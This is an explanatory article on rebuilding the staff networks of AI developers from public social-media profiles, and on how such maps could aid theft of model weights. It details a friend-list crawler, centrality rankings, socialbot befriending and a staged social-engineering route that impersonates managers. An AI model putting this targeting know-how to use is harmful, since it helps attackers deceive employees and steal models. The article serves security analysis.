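# Mapping the staff of frontier AI developers from public profiles, and the risk to model weights

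## What a staff network reveals, and why model weights raise the stakes

An organisation's informal staff network is the pattern of who knows whom among its employees. Employees publish parts of it in friend lists and job histories on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. *Organization Mining Using Online Social Networks* (Fire, Puzis and Elovici, 2013) showed that an outsider can use this information to reconstruct the network. Without access to any firm's internal records, the three researchers, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, collected public profiles of people at six well-known technology firms, linked those who were Facebook friends, and identified the most central people in the resulting network. On the measure of centrality that worked best, about three quarters of the twenty most central people at each firm were managers, on average.

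The finding may matter to frontier AI developers, the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable AI models. A spy or criminal could copy the weights of their models, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and use them immediately. If public profiles reveal a firm's managers, they might also reveal who can access the weights, although the people who manage staff aren't necessarily the ones with access.

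### Graphs, charts and friendships

In mathematics, a graph G = (V, E) is a set of points, called nodes (V), and a set of lines, called edges (E), that each join two nodes. In a graph of staff, each node is a person and each edge records a tie between two people. Fire and colleagues used a node for each Facebook user who worked at the target firm and drew an edge between any two who were Facebook friends. The graph for the smallest firm had 165 people and 726 ties, or about nine ties per person.

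An organisation chart is a graph too, but a very sparse one. In an invented firm of six, Ada runs the firm, Boris and Chen report to her, Dana and Eli report to Boris, and Femi reports to Chen. The chart has five lines because everybody except Ada has one boss. A graph of who actually talks to whom has seven: Ada with Boris and Chen, Boris with Eli, and Dana, who has been there longest, with Boris, Chen, Eli and Femi. Dana is at the bottom of the chart but has four of these lines, more than anybody else, while Ada has two. The gap between the two graphs grows quickly with size. A firm of 1,000 people has 999 reporting lines and 499,500 pairs who might know each other.

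Managers wanted to see the informal network among their staff long before Facebook existed. In *Informal Networks*, Krackhardt and Hanson (1993) mapped it from staff questionnaires and sorted ties into three kinds: advice ties, to people one asks for technical help; trust ties, to people one shares delicate political information with; and communication ties, to people one regularly talks to about work. Calling someone "well connected" means little without specifying the kind of tie, because a person can be central in one network and marginal in another. At one computer company (they changed the names), the head of the field design group had won the job through technical skill but was marginal in the trust network. The chief executive had guessed that this manager was near its centre. Another employee, whom many colleagues relied on for advice, had only one trust tie.

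Facebook friendship is not quite any of these three. One densely connected cluster of 78 people in the graph of a very large corporation was the company's amateur sports team. Other clusters were more informative. At the smallest firm, Fire and colleagues identified a start-up that the company had bought and found that its staff had almost no ties to everyone else, which suggests that the two businesses had never really merged. An outsider could infer this from the friend lists without any announcement from the firm.

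In 2013, the source of the data was newer than the idea. Fire and colleagues compare their work with a 2004 study of Hewlett-Packard that used more than a million internal emails. A company keeps its email logs behind its own security and decides who may study them, but it has no such control over its employees' friend lists.

Intelligence agencies call this sort of work open-source intelligence, or OSINT. The term usually means information gathered from sources that anyone may lawfully read, but the official US definition is wider. ODNI's *The INT of First Resort*, a strategy for 2024 to 2026 from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, includes whatever is "publicly or commercially available", so a database sold by a broker would also count. The material must also address a specific intelligence need, so a friend list would count only if it helped answer a question such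 as who runs a laboratory.

Under the strategy, agencies should also start with open sources and save their most sensitive methods for what those sources cannot supply. A competent attacker would presumably do the same, because collecting public information is cheap, legal and nearly undetectable. Fire and colleagues warned that a malicious user of such a graph might go on to send friend requests to staff or attack one chosen employee. They therefore withheld the firms' names and replaced employees' identities with arbitrary numbers in the data they released.

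### What a thief gets with the weights

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large collection of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. A frontier model's weights already filled terabytes of storage when the research organisation RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how developers might protect them. RAND focused on the weights ahead of training data or source code, partly because they carry the result of all the computing, data and improvements in method that went into the model. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND then put the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and an engineer may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

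The thief avoids the far larger cost of developing the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released; the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Someone who copies the weights gets the results of all this spending. Spending has since risen steeply. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, although those totals cover more than training.

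Model weights are more convenient to steal than most trade secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare weights with the techniques and know-how behind them. A stolen training method is useful only to somebody with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, while a stolen weight file provides "immediate, deployable capability". The researchers also argue that a good method can be worth more than any single model because it improves every later one, whereas a stolen model stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft. A criminal group that wants a powerful model now should therefore prefer the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might well prefer the know-how.

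Stolen weights have a second kind of value that a stolen chemical formula doesn't really have, because the thief can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. While a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. No one can recall a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

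Current defences would probably not stop the strongest attackers. RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, each matched to a more capable class of attacker than the last. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that both companies are at or just below level three. A developer at level three can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably keep out skilled government hackers.

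### Insiders, willing and otherwise

An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but the weights are terabytes of numbers, so a thief needs access to the systems that store them. RAND lists 38 ways to get that access or move closer to it, in nine categories. Many involve no employee, such as exploiting a flaw in unpatched software. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how feasible several of the methods were, but they largely agreed that insiders posed a significant risk.

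*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, repair staff and former staff. The narrower sense that matters for theft is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure.

A willing insider may want money, or revenge for a missed promotion, and may act alone or with an outside group that recruited them. A coerced insider acts because someone has leverage over them. RAND includes extortion in its list. Anthropic's stock-market filing warns investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

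Employees can also cause harm without meaning to, when somebody deceives them into opening an attachment, giving up a password or approving a request. This is called social engineering. CISA classes a click on a fraudulent email as an accidental threat. RAND groups social engineering with password cracking as a way to take over somebody's credentials, and lists bribery, extortion and planted job candidates separately under human intelligence. Deceiving staff has also become easier. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA's revised guide for employers warns that outsiders could fool staff with AI-written messages or deepfakes, which are fabricated audio or video of a real person.

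A staff network is therefore more useful for deceiving staff than for recruiting or extorting them. A false message is more believable when it seems to come from somebody the recipient knows, and a graph of friendships records who knows whom. It contains nothing about the debts, grievances or secrets that a recruiter or an extortionist would need.

### From a public profile to a stolen model

Put together, the route from public data to theft has six stages:

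1. Employees leave public traces of where they work and whom they know.
2. Somebody rebuilds the staff network from those traces. People who post nothing will be missing from it.
3. They rank the people in the graph by position. The ranking may pick out the sports team's organiser instead of anyone important.
4. The people at the top of the ranking turn out to have weight access, meaning standing or requestable permission to use the systems that store or process the weights.
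5. The attacker approaches one of them, and the approach works. The employee might just as well ignore it, or report it.
6. That one person's access is enough to copy the weights and get them out, past whatever limits and alarms the developer has installed.

Each stage can fail even if all the earlier ones succeeded, so success at one is not evidence that the next will work. The chances of success also multiply across the steps. If, for illustration, each of the five steps between stages has an 80 per cent chance of working once the attacker reaches it, the whole route works about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the match to weight access instead holds only 5 per cent of the time, and the other steps are unchanged, the figure falls to about 2 per cent.

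An attacker can, however, try more than once. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher where many attempts are likely. If an attacker made twenty independent approaches, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be almost 90 per cent. But approaches to colleagues are hardly independent, because the first person to report one puts the others on guard.

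Blocking this route would not make the weights safe either, because attackers can use others. Anthropic says in its filing that people have sought jobs there under false identities. An applicant hired that way becomes an insider and does not need a staff graph to find one.

At the fourth stage, people tend to confuse the claim that public data reveals who leads an organisation with the claim that it reveals who can take the weights. Fire and colleagues could test the first claim because job titles are often public. They ranked people by position in the graph, then looked up their jobs. Testing the second claim would require a list of who holds which permissions, which is inside the developer's access-control system.

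The invented firm of six shows how much the claims can differ. A ranking by number of ties puts Dana first and Femi, whose only tie is to Dana, last. If Dana looks after the storage that holds the weights, the ranking puts the right person first, but if Femi does, it puts the right person last. The graph is identical in both cases, so an outsider could not tell from it who looks after the storage, however carefully they rebuilt the graph.

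The first claim may matter more for the theft of know-how. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a developer can gather its weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and the heads of researchers and executives. Someone who wants to learn those methods has good reason to find out who leads. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A hidden microphone can record a conversation about methods but can't capture terabytes of weights. Most work with a model does not require anyone to read the full weights, as RAND notes, so a developer can in principle limit the number of people able to copy them.

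Even so, knowing who leads could help a thief steal the weights. A manager may be the person who approves someone else's access, and an engineer is more likely to act on a message that appears to come from their own manager. In the invented firm, an attacker who had never heard of Femi might still reach the storage by pretending to be Chen.

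## Rebuilding a staff network from public profiles

To rebuild a firm's staff network, an outsider first has to find its staff. Facebook had 1.11 billion monthly users in 2013, and very few worked for any one company. Fire and colleagues searched Facebook with a crawler, a program that reads web pages and uses each page's contents to choose the next.

### How the crawler found employees

The crawler started from a few known employees of the firm, who can be found with a search engine. It checked each person's profile for the employer's name or a common abbreviation. If it found either, it added the person's friends to a queue; otherwise, it dropped the person. It always read next the queued profile with the most friends among the confirmed employees.

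One version of the crawler ran until the queue was empty. A second stopped once nobody in the queue had more than one friend at the firm and the last thousand profiles it checked included no employees.

The ordering works because of homophily, the tendency of people with something in common, such as an employer, to be connected. Somebody with six friends at a firm is much more likely to work there than somebody with one. An ordinary breadth-first crawler doesn't use this pattern. It reads all the friends of its starting people, then all the friends of those friends, and so on. Fire and colleagues first tried this kind of crawler, and it collected many irrelevant profiles and often missed the firm's employees.

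Suppose each of the six employees of the invented firm also has 300 friends outside it, with no overlaps, and both crawlers start from Boris and Chen. In its first round, the breadth-first crawler reads 603 profiles, which belong to 600 outsiders plus Ada, Dana and Eli. Its second round has about 180,000 profiles, including Femi's. The other crawler first reads the profiles of Ada and Dana, who are each friends with both Boris and Chen, and then that of Eli, who by then also has two friends confirmed as employees. It has found five of the six employees after reading five profiles.

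Femi is harder to find because Femi's only tie is to Dana, and 1,500 outsiders also have one friend at the firm. If the crawler checks these profiles in random order and stops after a thousand failures, it misses Femi about one time in three. So the method is weakest on people like Femi, who may be the one who looks after the weights but has few ties to colleagues.

### How much of each firm it found

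In 2012 the crawler read 77,288 profiles and identified 17,093 of them (22 per cent) as belonging to employees of the six firms, with 262,780 ties between these employees. (The study also gives a total of 17,096, but its figures for the individual firms add up to 17,093.) In the coverage column below, coverage is the number of employees found divided by the staff number that the company or another public source gave.

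| Firm | Total staff | Profiles read | Employees found | Share of profiles read | Ties | Coverage of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, hardware | 500–1,000 | 22,992 | 165 | 0.7% | 726 | 17–33% |
| Small, software | 1,000–2,000 | 3,312 | 320 | 10% | 2,369 | 16–32% |
| Medium, telecoms | 2,000–10,000 | 11,247 | 1,429 | 13% | 32,876 | 14–71% |
| Medium, software | 10,000–20,000 | 7,422 | 3,862 | 52% | 87,324 | 19–39% |
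| Large, IT | over 50,000 | 13,505 | 5,793 | 43% | 45,266 | under 12% |
| Large, technology | over 50,000 | 18,810 | 5,524 | 29% | 94,219 | under 12% |

The study defines precision as the share of profiles read that belonged to employees, so low precision means the crawler read many outsiders' profiles. At the small hardware firm, it read about 139 profiles for every employee it found. A small firm soon runs out of employees to find, but a crawler that has to empty its queue keeps reading outsiders' profiles. The stricter stopping rule probably helped at the small and medium firms, but each version of the crawler ran on different companies, so comparing their figures is not a fair test of the rule.

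Coverage matters more to an attacker, and it was modest. Even at the firm where more than half the profiles were hits, the crawler found at most about two in five employees. The true figures for current staff are probably lower, because former employees who never updated their profiles count as hits.

Coverage of ties is harder to estimate, since a tie appears only if the crawler finds both people. A crawler that found a random third of the staff would have about a ninth of the ties among them (⅓ × ⅓). This crawler was more likely to find people with many friends at the firm, so it should have captured a larger share of the ties, but its graph would overstate how many friends the typical employee has there.

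### Offices, divisions and a start-up

With the graph built, Fire and colleagues divided it into communities, groups whose members have many ties to each other and few to everyone else. The standard score for such a division is modularity:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (k/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of ties inside a group, k is the sum of its members' tie counts, and m is the number of ties in the whole graph. The first term is the share of all ties that fall inside the group, and the second is the share expected there if each person had the same number of ties as now but formed them at random. The researchers' algorithm starts with each person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises Q the most.

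At the small hardware firm, this produced five communities, which contained 569 of the 726 ties. One was the acquired start-up. Its 46 people had 197 ties among themselves, so about 19 per cent of possible pairs were friends, compared with 5 per cent across the firm.

This kind of algorithm returns groups without names, so the researchers looked up the jobs and home cities of several dozen members of each major group and labelled it according to the majority. Only 28 per cent of the employees gave any job details on Facebook, so much of this information came from LinkedIn and search results. The labels showed where the firms based different kinds of work. One large corporation had its support engineers in South America and a sales and marketing group in Eastern Europe. The small software firm had project managers in more than seven cities.

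Some of the labels rest on very little evidence. The small software firm's "North American group" had four members, and the researchers knew the job of only one. At the telecoms firm, they labelled a community of 425 people "senior management" after classifying 129 of them, but 425 would be an unusually large number of senior managers for a company with at most 10,000 staff. A group's density doesn't indicate its role either. Nearly half of all possible pairs in the amateur sports team were friends, a higher share than in the start-up.

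The number of communities found in a firm can also vary from one analysis to the next. Two later studies from the same laboratory used another algorithm, Markov clustering, on what appears to be the same graph of 309 people and 1,859 ties. One reported 21 clusters and the other 35, presumably because the settings differed.

### What fake accounts added

Those two studies were mainly about socialbots, a more intrusive method that uses automated fake accounts to seek connections with real users. *Organizational Intrusion* (Elishar, Fire and colleagues, 2012) tested them on staff at two technology firms. *The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* (Elyashar, 2016), a master's thesis by the same lead researcher with his name spelled differently, added a third firm and a second experiment.

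In the first experiment, a crawler used a passive account with no friends to collect what any registered Facebook user could see of each firm's staff. An active account then befriended some of the employees, and the crawler ran again through that account. The difference between the two resulting graphs is roughly what employees showed to friends but not to strangers.

Employees accepted 142 of the 289 friend requests, with rates of 45, 56 and 45 per cent at the three firms. The first firm's graph grew from 309 people to 330, the second's from 413 to 469 and the third's from 1,484 to 1,675, increases of 7 to 14 per cent. The number of ties grew by 8 to 22 per cent. Some of the new people may have appeared only because they joined Facebook or changed their settings between the two readings.

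Befriending staff seems to have added little to what the passive account had already collected. At the third firm, which had about 5,000 employees, befriending 25 of them raised coverage from about 30 per cent to about a third. At the two firms where Elishar and colleagues checked, the share of managers among the twenty most central people did not change. So in 2012 strangers could already see most of what the method could find, though this would not hold where staff hide more information.

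In the second experiment, Elyashar tried to befriend ten randomly chosen employees at each of several organisations, on Facebook and on Xing, a professional network. The platforms blocked four of the nine accounts before they could finish. Of the other five, the three on Facebook befriended five, seven and four of their ten targets, and the two on Xing befriended two and six, for a total of 24 out of 50. If each blocked account had also had ten targets and befriended none, the rate would be 24 out of 90, or 27 per cent. That is a better guide to an attacker's prospects than the thesis's headline figure of "up to 70%".

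One blocked account had posed as a colleague. Several employees looked up the name in their company's personnel software, and some told the account's operator outright that it was a fake. The people who accepted a request only let a stranger see their profile, which is much less serious than handing over a password or opening a file.

An earlier experiment suggests why a staff graph would help a fake account. Researchers at the University of British Columbia ran about a hundred socialbots on Facebook for eight weeks. According to UBC, about one in five strangers accepted a friend request, compared with 60 per cent of people who had a friend in common with the socialbot. Colleagues tend to have friends in common, so once one employee accepts a request, others become more likely to accept.

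All these studies involved deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. Elyashar's thesis defends this on the grounds that the initial collection used only public data, that the fake profiles showed no identifiable real person, and that ignoring a weakness does not remove it. The first argument applies only to the passive account. The active accounts were meant to see what employees had chosen not to make public, and anyone who accepted a request could also expose ties to colleagues who had not. Ben-Gurion University did not require approval from its ethics committee. The Canadian team had approval from its university's ethics board, according to lecture slides from UBC, and its socialbots still harvested 46,500 email addresses.

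### What has changed since 2012

The original crawler needed friend lists that strangers could read. Facebook users can hide theirs, and LinkedIn is more restrictive. According to a copy of LinkedIn's help text in the State of Indiana's *What People Can See on Your Profile*, a member's direct connections can see the member's connection list unless the member hides it, and everyone else sees only shared connections. A passive account with no connections would therefore get job histories from LinkedIn but not who is connected to whom.

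Hiding one's friend list protects less than it seems to, because each friendship also appears on the other person's list. If half of a firm's staff hid their lists, independently of one another, three quarters of the friendships among staff would still be visible. If 80 per cent did, 36 per cent would still be visible.

LinkedIn is also limiting what members can download about their own connections. From 20 December 2026, the file will omit each connection's email address, current company and job title (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn implements restrictions on personal data access*). It will still include names, profile links and the date of each connection. An intruder who took over an employee's account could therefore still download a list of that employee's connections, but would have to look up their jobs separately.

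American law on scraping, the automated copying of web pages, has been mixed. The best-known case involved hiQ Labs, whose products included one that predicted which employees were likely to leave a company. LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter in 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn’s War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter*. In April 2022 a federal appeals court held that the main US anti-hacking law probably does not forbid scraping a public website against its owner's wishes. Crocker (2022) welcomed the ruling in *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn’t a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*.

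The ruling did not protect hiQ, because scraping that isn't hacking can still breach a contract. LinkedIn's user agreement prohibits members from scraping the site, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a permanent ban. The ban covers fake accounts and scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not, according to Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn reach proposed settlement in landmark scraping case* (2022). It came from a judgment the two sides agreed between themselves, so it does not settle the question for anyone else.

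LinkedIn has continued to sue companies that sell its members' data. In October 2025 it accused one of them, ProAPIs, of running millions of fake accounts and charging customers up to $15,000 a month (Paganini, 2025, *LinkedIn sues ProAPIs for $15K/Month LinkedIn data scraping scheme*). LinkedIn said it usually blocked the accounts within hours, but each could copy hundreds of profiles first. In September 2026 a judge finalised a deal requiring ProAPIs and a partner firm to stop scraping and delete the data (Smalley, 2026, *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*).

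Not every platform has won in court. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's complaint against SerpApi, a company that copies and resells search results, because Google had not plausibly shown that its anti-scraping system acted with the copyright owners' authority. The case may return, judging by the title of Law360's report, *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Search results matter here because they can supply a crawler's starting names.

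The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects personal data even when the person has published it, so a company that compiled a staff graph of people in Europe would need a legal basis and would normally have to tell them. California's privacy law is looser because it exempts information that people have made available to the general public.

These rules restrain researchers and legitimate businesses far more than spies. A foreign intelligence service won't honour a user agreement, and it may not need to scrape anything. LinkedIn alleged that scraped profiles can end up combined with other information in private databases, according to iTnews' *LinkedIn sues alleged data scrapers that use millions of fake site accounts*. A data broker, a company that trades in personal information, could sell such a database without ever learning what the buyer wants it for. Deleting the original would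 not remove the copies already sold.

An attacker today would probably find friendship data harder to collect than Fire and colleagues did, but job histories easier to obtain. The technical barriers are also becoming harder to maintain. A researcher quoted by Bloomberg Government says better AI has made it "really challenging" to tell whether a real person is behind an account.

### Other kinds of tie

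An outsider who can't see friend lists can infer ties from other data, such as who follows whom, who has written papers together, or who worked at the firm at the same time. Each source produces a different graph, with its own false ties between people who don't know or work with each other.

Facebook friends at the same firm don't necessarily work together. They may know each other from school, or have stayed connected long after one of them moved to another division. But both people had to agree to the tie, so at least one of them usually knows the other. Even this isn't guaranteed, because people have accepted friend requests from socialbots.

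On sites such as X, one person can follow another without being followed back. Thousands of people follow a well-known researcher who has never heard of them, so follower counts measure fame. Keeping only pairs who follow each other removes most of these false ties, but people in the same field often follow each other without ever working together. This filter also drops colleagues who work side by side and have no reason to follow each other online. Comments and reactions on posts, which LinkedIn accused ProAPIs of copying, have similar faults.

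Co-authorship is better evidence that people have worked together, since two people who wrote a paper together almost certainly exchanged drafts. It is weaker evidence when the author list is long. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 ties, so a paper with 200 authors creates 19,900, most of them between people who may never have spoken. One common correction gives each tie from a paper a weight of 1/(n − 1), so the tie on a two-author paper counts as 1 and a tie on the 200-author paper counts as about 0.005. Weighting can't add the people who don't publish, and these are likely to include many of the staff who run a company's computers and storage.

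Shared employment dates are the easiest evidence of a tie to get, because LinkedIn members display their job histories and brokers sell them. They are also the weakest evidence. A firm's current employees all overlap with one another, so a graph of them contains every possible tie and has no structure. If the graph includes former staff, the people with the most ties are those who have been there longest. Matching on office, team or a previous shared employer removes some ties, but two people who overlapped in a large office may still be strangers.

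The choice of tie can change who looks important. In the invented firm of six, Dana ranks first by friendship. Suppose everybody follows Ada, who speaks for the firm in public, and Ada has written the firm's only paper with Boris and Eli. Ada then ranks first by follows. By co-authorship, Ada, Boris and Eli rank equally, and the other three, including Dana, have no ties. By employment dates, all six have five ties each, and this is the only one of the four graphs in which nobody ranks above Femi.

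## Ranking people by their position in the network

Once an outsider has chosen a kind of tie and built the graph, they can rank the people in it by centrality, a measure of how well placed each person is. There are many centrality measures because "well placed" can mean several things, such as knowing a lot of people or being the only link between two groups. Fire and colleagues calculated eight of them for every employee they found. Five are worth learning in detail: degree, closeness, betweenness, eigenvector centrality and PageRank.

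These measures can disagree even about ten people. David Krackhardt, who co-wrote the questionnaire study of informal networks, illustrated this in 1990 with a fictional network known as the kite graph. Hagberg and Swart list its 18 ties in *small.py*, a file in NetworkX, the software that Fire and colleagues used for their calculations. Seven of the ten people form a dense group. Heather knows two of the seven, Ike knows Heather, and Jane knows only Ike.

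| Person | Friends (initials) | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre | B, C, D, F | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.023 | 0.352 | 0.102 |
| Beverley | A, D, E, G | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.023 | 0.352 | 0.102 |
| Carol | A, D, F | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.079 |
| Diane | A, B, C, E, F, G | **0.667** | 0.600 | 0.102 | **0.481** | **0.147** |
| Ed | B, D, G | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.079 |
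| Fernando | A, C, D, G, H | 0.556 | **0.643** | 0.231 | 0.398 | 0.129 |
| Garth | B, D, E, F, H | 0.556 | **0.643** | 0.231 | 0.398 | 0.129 |
| Heather | F, G, I | 0.333 | 0.600 | **0.389** | 0.196 | 0.095 |
| Ike | H, J | 0.222 | 0.429 | 0.222 | 0.048 | 0.086 |
| Jane | I | 0.111 | 0.310 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.051 |

The first three columns of scores match those in NetworkX's *Krackhardt Centrality*, and the eigenvector scores match those in the course notes *Positions and Influence*. The PageRank scores follow from the formula below.

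### Five ways to score the same ten people

Degree is the number of ties a person has, usually divided by the largest number they could have:

degree(v) = k(v) / (n − 1)

Here v is the person, k(v) is the number of their ties and n is the number of people in the graph. Diane has six ties out of a possible nine, so her score is 6/9 = 0.667, the highest of the ten. A person gets a high degree score by knowing many colleagues, whoever they are, so in a company the top scorer might be someone who organises social events.

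Closeness also takes account of people further away:

closeness(v) = (n − 1) / Σ d(v, u)

The distance d(v, u) is the smallest number of ties between v and another person u, and the sum covers everyone except v. Fernando is one step from five people, two steps from Beverley, Ed and Ike, and three steps from Jane. His distances add up to 5 + 6 + 3 = 14, so his score is 9/14 = 0.643. Diane has one more friend than Fernando but doesn't know Heather, so she is two steps from Heather, three from Ike and four from Jane. Her distances add up to 15, and her score is 0.600. Fernando and Garth share first place.

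Closeness ranks people higher the shorter their paths are to everyone else in the network, so a project manager with friends in several departments would typically score well. The textbook chapter *Centrality* points out that the formula only works properly if the graph is in one piece, because people in separate pieces are infinitely far apart.

For betweenness, one looks at every pair of other people and asks how often the shortest route between them passes through v:

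betweenness(v) = Σ [ σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t) ] ÷ [ (n − 1)(n − 2) / 2 ]

The sum runs over all pairs s and t. For each pair, σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes between them and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v. The second bracket is the number of pairs, which is 36 in the kite. Ike and Jane can reach the seven people in the dense group only through Heather, so she is on the route for 2 × 7 = 14 pairs. She is on the route for no other pair, so her score is 14/36 = 0.389. If a pair has several equally short routes, each person is credited with the fraction that pass through them. Diane can reach Heather through Fernando or Garth, so each of them gets half.

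Heather has the highest betweenness with only three ties, half as many as Diane. People score high on betweenness when they link parts of the network that are otherwise poorly connected. At a real firm, the top scorer might be the one engineer who keeps in touch with both an acquired start-up and the parent company.

Eigenvector centrality counts a person's ties but gives more weight to ties with people who themselves score highly:

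x(v) = (1/λ) Σ x(u)

The sum runs over v's friends. Each score depends on other people's scores, so a computer can solve it by giving everybody a score of 1, replacing each score with the sum of the friends' scores, scaling the results back down and repeating until the proportions settle. Each round then multiplies the scores by the same factor λ, called the leading eigenvalue, before they are scaled down. In the kite, λ is about 4.31. Heather's friends score 0.398, 0.398 and 0.048, which add up to 0.844, so her score is 0.844/4.31 = 0.196. Carol also has three friends, but all of them are in the dense group, so she scores 0.286. Belonging to the inner circle raises a person's score, so this measure could pick out a chief of staff who knows few people, provided those few are well connected.

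PageRank, which Google's founders designed for ranking web pages, is similar except that each person divides their score equally among their friends:

P(v) = (1 − α)/n + α Σ P(u)/k(u)

The sum again runs over v's friends, and α is usually 0.85. Everybody gets a fixed amount, here 0.015, plus 85 per cent of what their friends pass on. Fernando and Garth each pass Heather a fifth of their score of 0.129, and Ike passes her half of his score of 0.086. Her score is 0.015 + 0.85 × (0.026 + 0.026 + 0.043), or about 0.095.

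Because PageRank divides each person's score among their friends, Ike ranks above Carol even though he has two friends and she has three. Jane knows only Ike, so her whole share goes to him. People therefore score higher when they are the main contact of people who have few others. A team leader whose new recruits know no one else at the firm would score high.

### Why eight measures are not eight tests

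Fire and colleagues used these five measures and three more, called HITS, communicability and load. They found that people who scored highly on any of the eight were often managers. Several of the measures involve nearly the same calculation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

HITS gives each web page a hub score, which is high if it links to many good authorities, and an authority score, which is high if many good hubs link to it. These scores can differ because web links have a direction, but Facebook friendship is mutual, so both are calculated by adding up the scores of a person's friends, as in eigenvector centrality. HITS and eigenvector centrality must therefore produce the same ranking in any connected graph with at least one triangle of mutual friends. In the published table of how many managers each measure found, the two have identical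 counts for all six firms, in both the top ten and the top twenty.

The communicability column differs from those two in only one cell. This measure, also called subgraph centrality, counts the walks that start from a person and return to them, and gives long walks much less weight. It combines many patterns in the graph, each weighted by e raised to the pattern's eigenvalue, so a pattern whose eigenvalue is higher by 5 gets about 150 times the weight. The leading eigenvalue is at least the average number of ties per person, which was 46 at the telecoms firm. If the next eigenvalue is well below the leading one, the leading pattern, which is eigenvector centrality, almost entirely determines the scores.

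Load is similar to betweenness. It usually means the traffic each person would carry if everyone sent everyone else a message by the shortest route. When there are several shortest routes, load splits the message equally among the next people in line at each fork, whereas betweenness splits it equally among the complete routes. Each person in the kite has the same load and betweenness scores, and the two columns in the 2013 table differ in one cell.

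PageRank is related to degree in the same way, though more loosely. With α set to 1, PageRank on a friendship graph is exactly proportional to the number of ties. At 0.85 the two can diverge, as they do for Ike and Carol, and the PageRank and degree columns in the table differ in several places.

That leaves about four distinct measures, and even these tend to agree. *Centrality* compares degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality in a network of 34 members of a university karate club. The correlations between them ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. Any fault in the data also affects all eight measures in the 2013 study; for example, a person the crawler missed would be absent from every ranking.

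*Centrality* warns against calculating several measures and reporting only the one that gives the desired answer. Fire and colleagues avoided this by publishing results for all eight measures, but their headline figure is for closeness, which did best. An attacker who chose closeness for that reason should expect it to do slightly worse at the next firm, since some of its small lead was probably luck.

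Switching measures wouldn't let an attacker find every overlooked person either. If all of one person's friends are also friends with a second person, or are that second person, no common measure will rank the first above the second. In the invented firm of six, Femi's only friend is Dana, who is also friends with Boris, Chen and Eli, so Femi cannot outrank any of those four. The rule doesn't settle whether Femi could outrank Ada, who isn't friends with Dana, but Femi comes last or ties for last on all five measures.

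### What police analysts already knew

Police ranked people by their ties long before Facebook. *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence* (Sparrow, 1991) describes how investigators drew charts of suspects from surveillance reports, phone records and bank transfers. In their training manuals, the FBI and London's Metropolitan Police told analysts to count each suspect's known associates and treat whoever had the most as central.

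Sparrow, at Harvard, warned that this count may only show "who you know most about". Police who watch a suspect closely record more of that suspect's contacts, which raises the count and gives them a reason to keep watching. Such data will always miss some people and links, and the gaps are not random because they depend on the investigators' assumptions. Data from a crawler that finds employees through their friends is also incomplete and biased, but the bias comes from the search method and people's privacy settings.

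It is also hard to say where a criminal network ends. Important criminals are often important because they have links to several organisations, so an analyst has no obvious rule for whom to leave out. Sparrow thought this made closeness "quite arbitrary".

In the kite, the rankings can depend heavily on whom the analyst includes. Suppose Ike and Jane are contractors and the analyst maps only employees. Diane's distances to the other seven now add up to 8 and Fernando's to 9, so Diane ranks first on closeness. She also ranks first on betweenness, because Heather no longer lies on a shortest path between any two others and her score falls to zero. Removing the two people with the fewest ties has put Diane first on all three measures, which previously disagreed. A firm's boundary is clearer than a gang's, but an outsider still has to decide whether to include contractors, former staff and people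 at partner companies.

Even the definition of a measure can vary. Sparrow judges closeness by the distance to the farthest person rather than the total distance to everyone. Heather would rank first on the full kite by that definition, since she can reach everybody within two steps.

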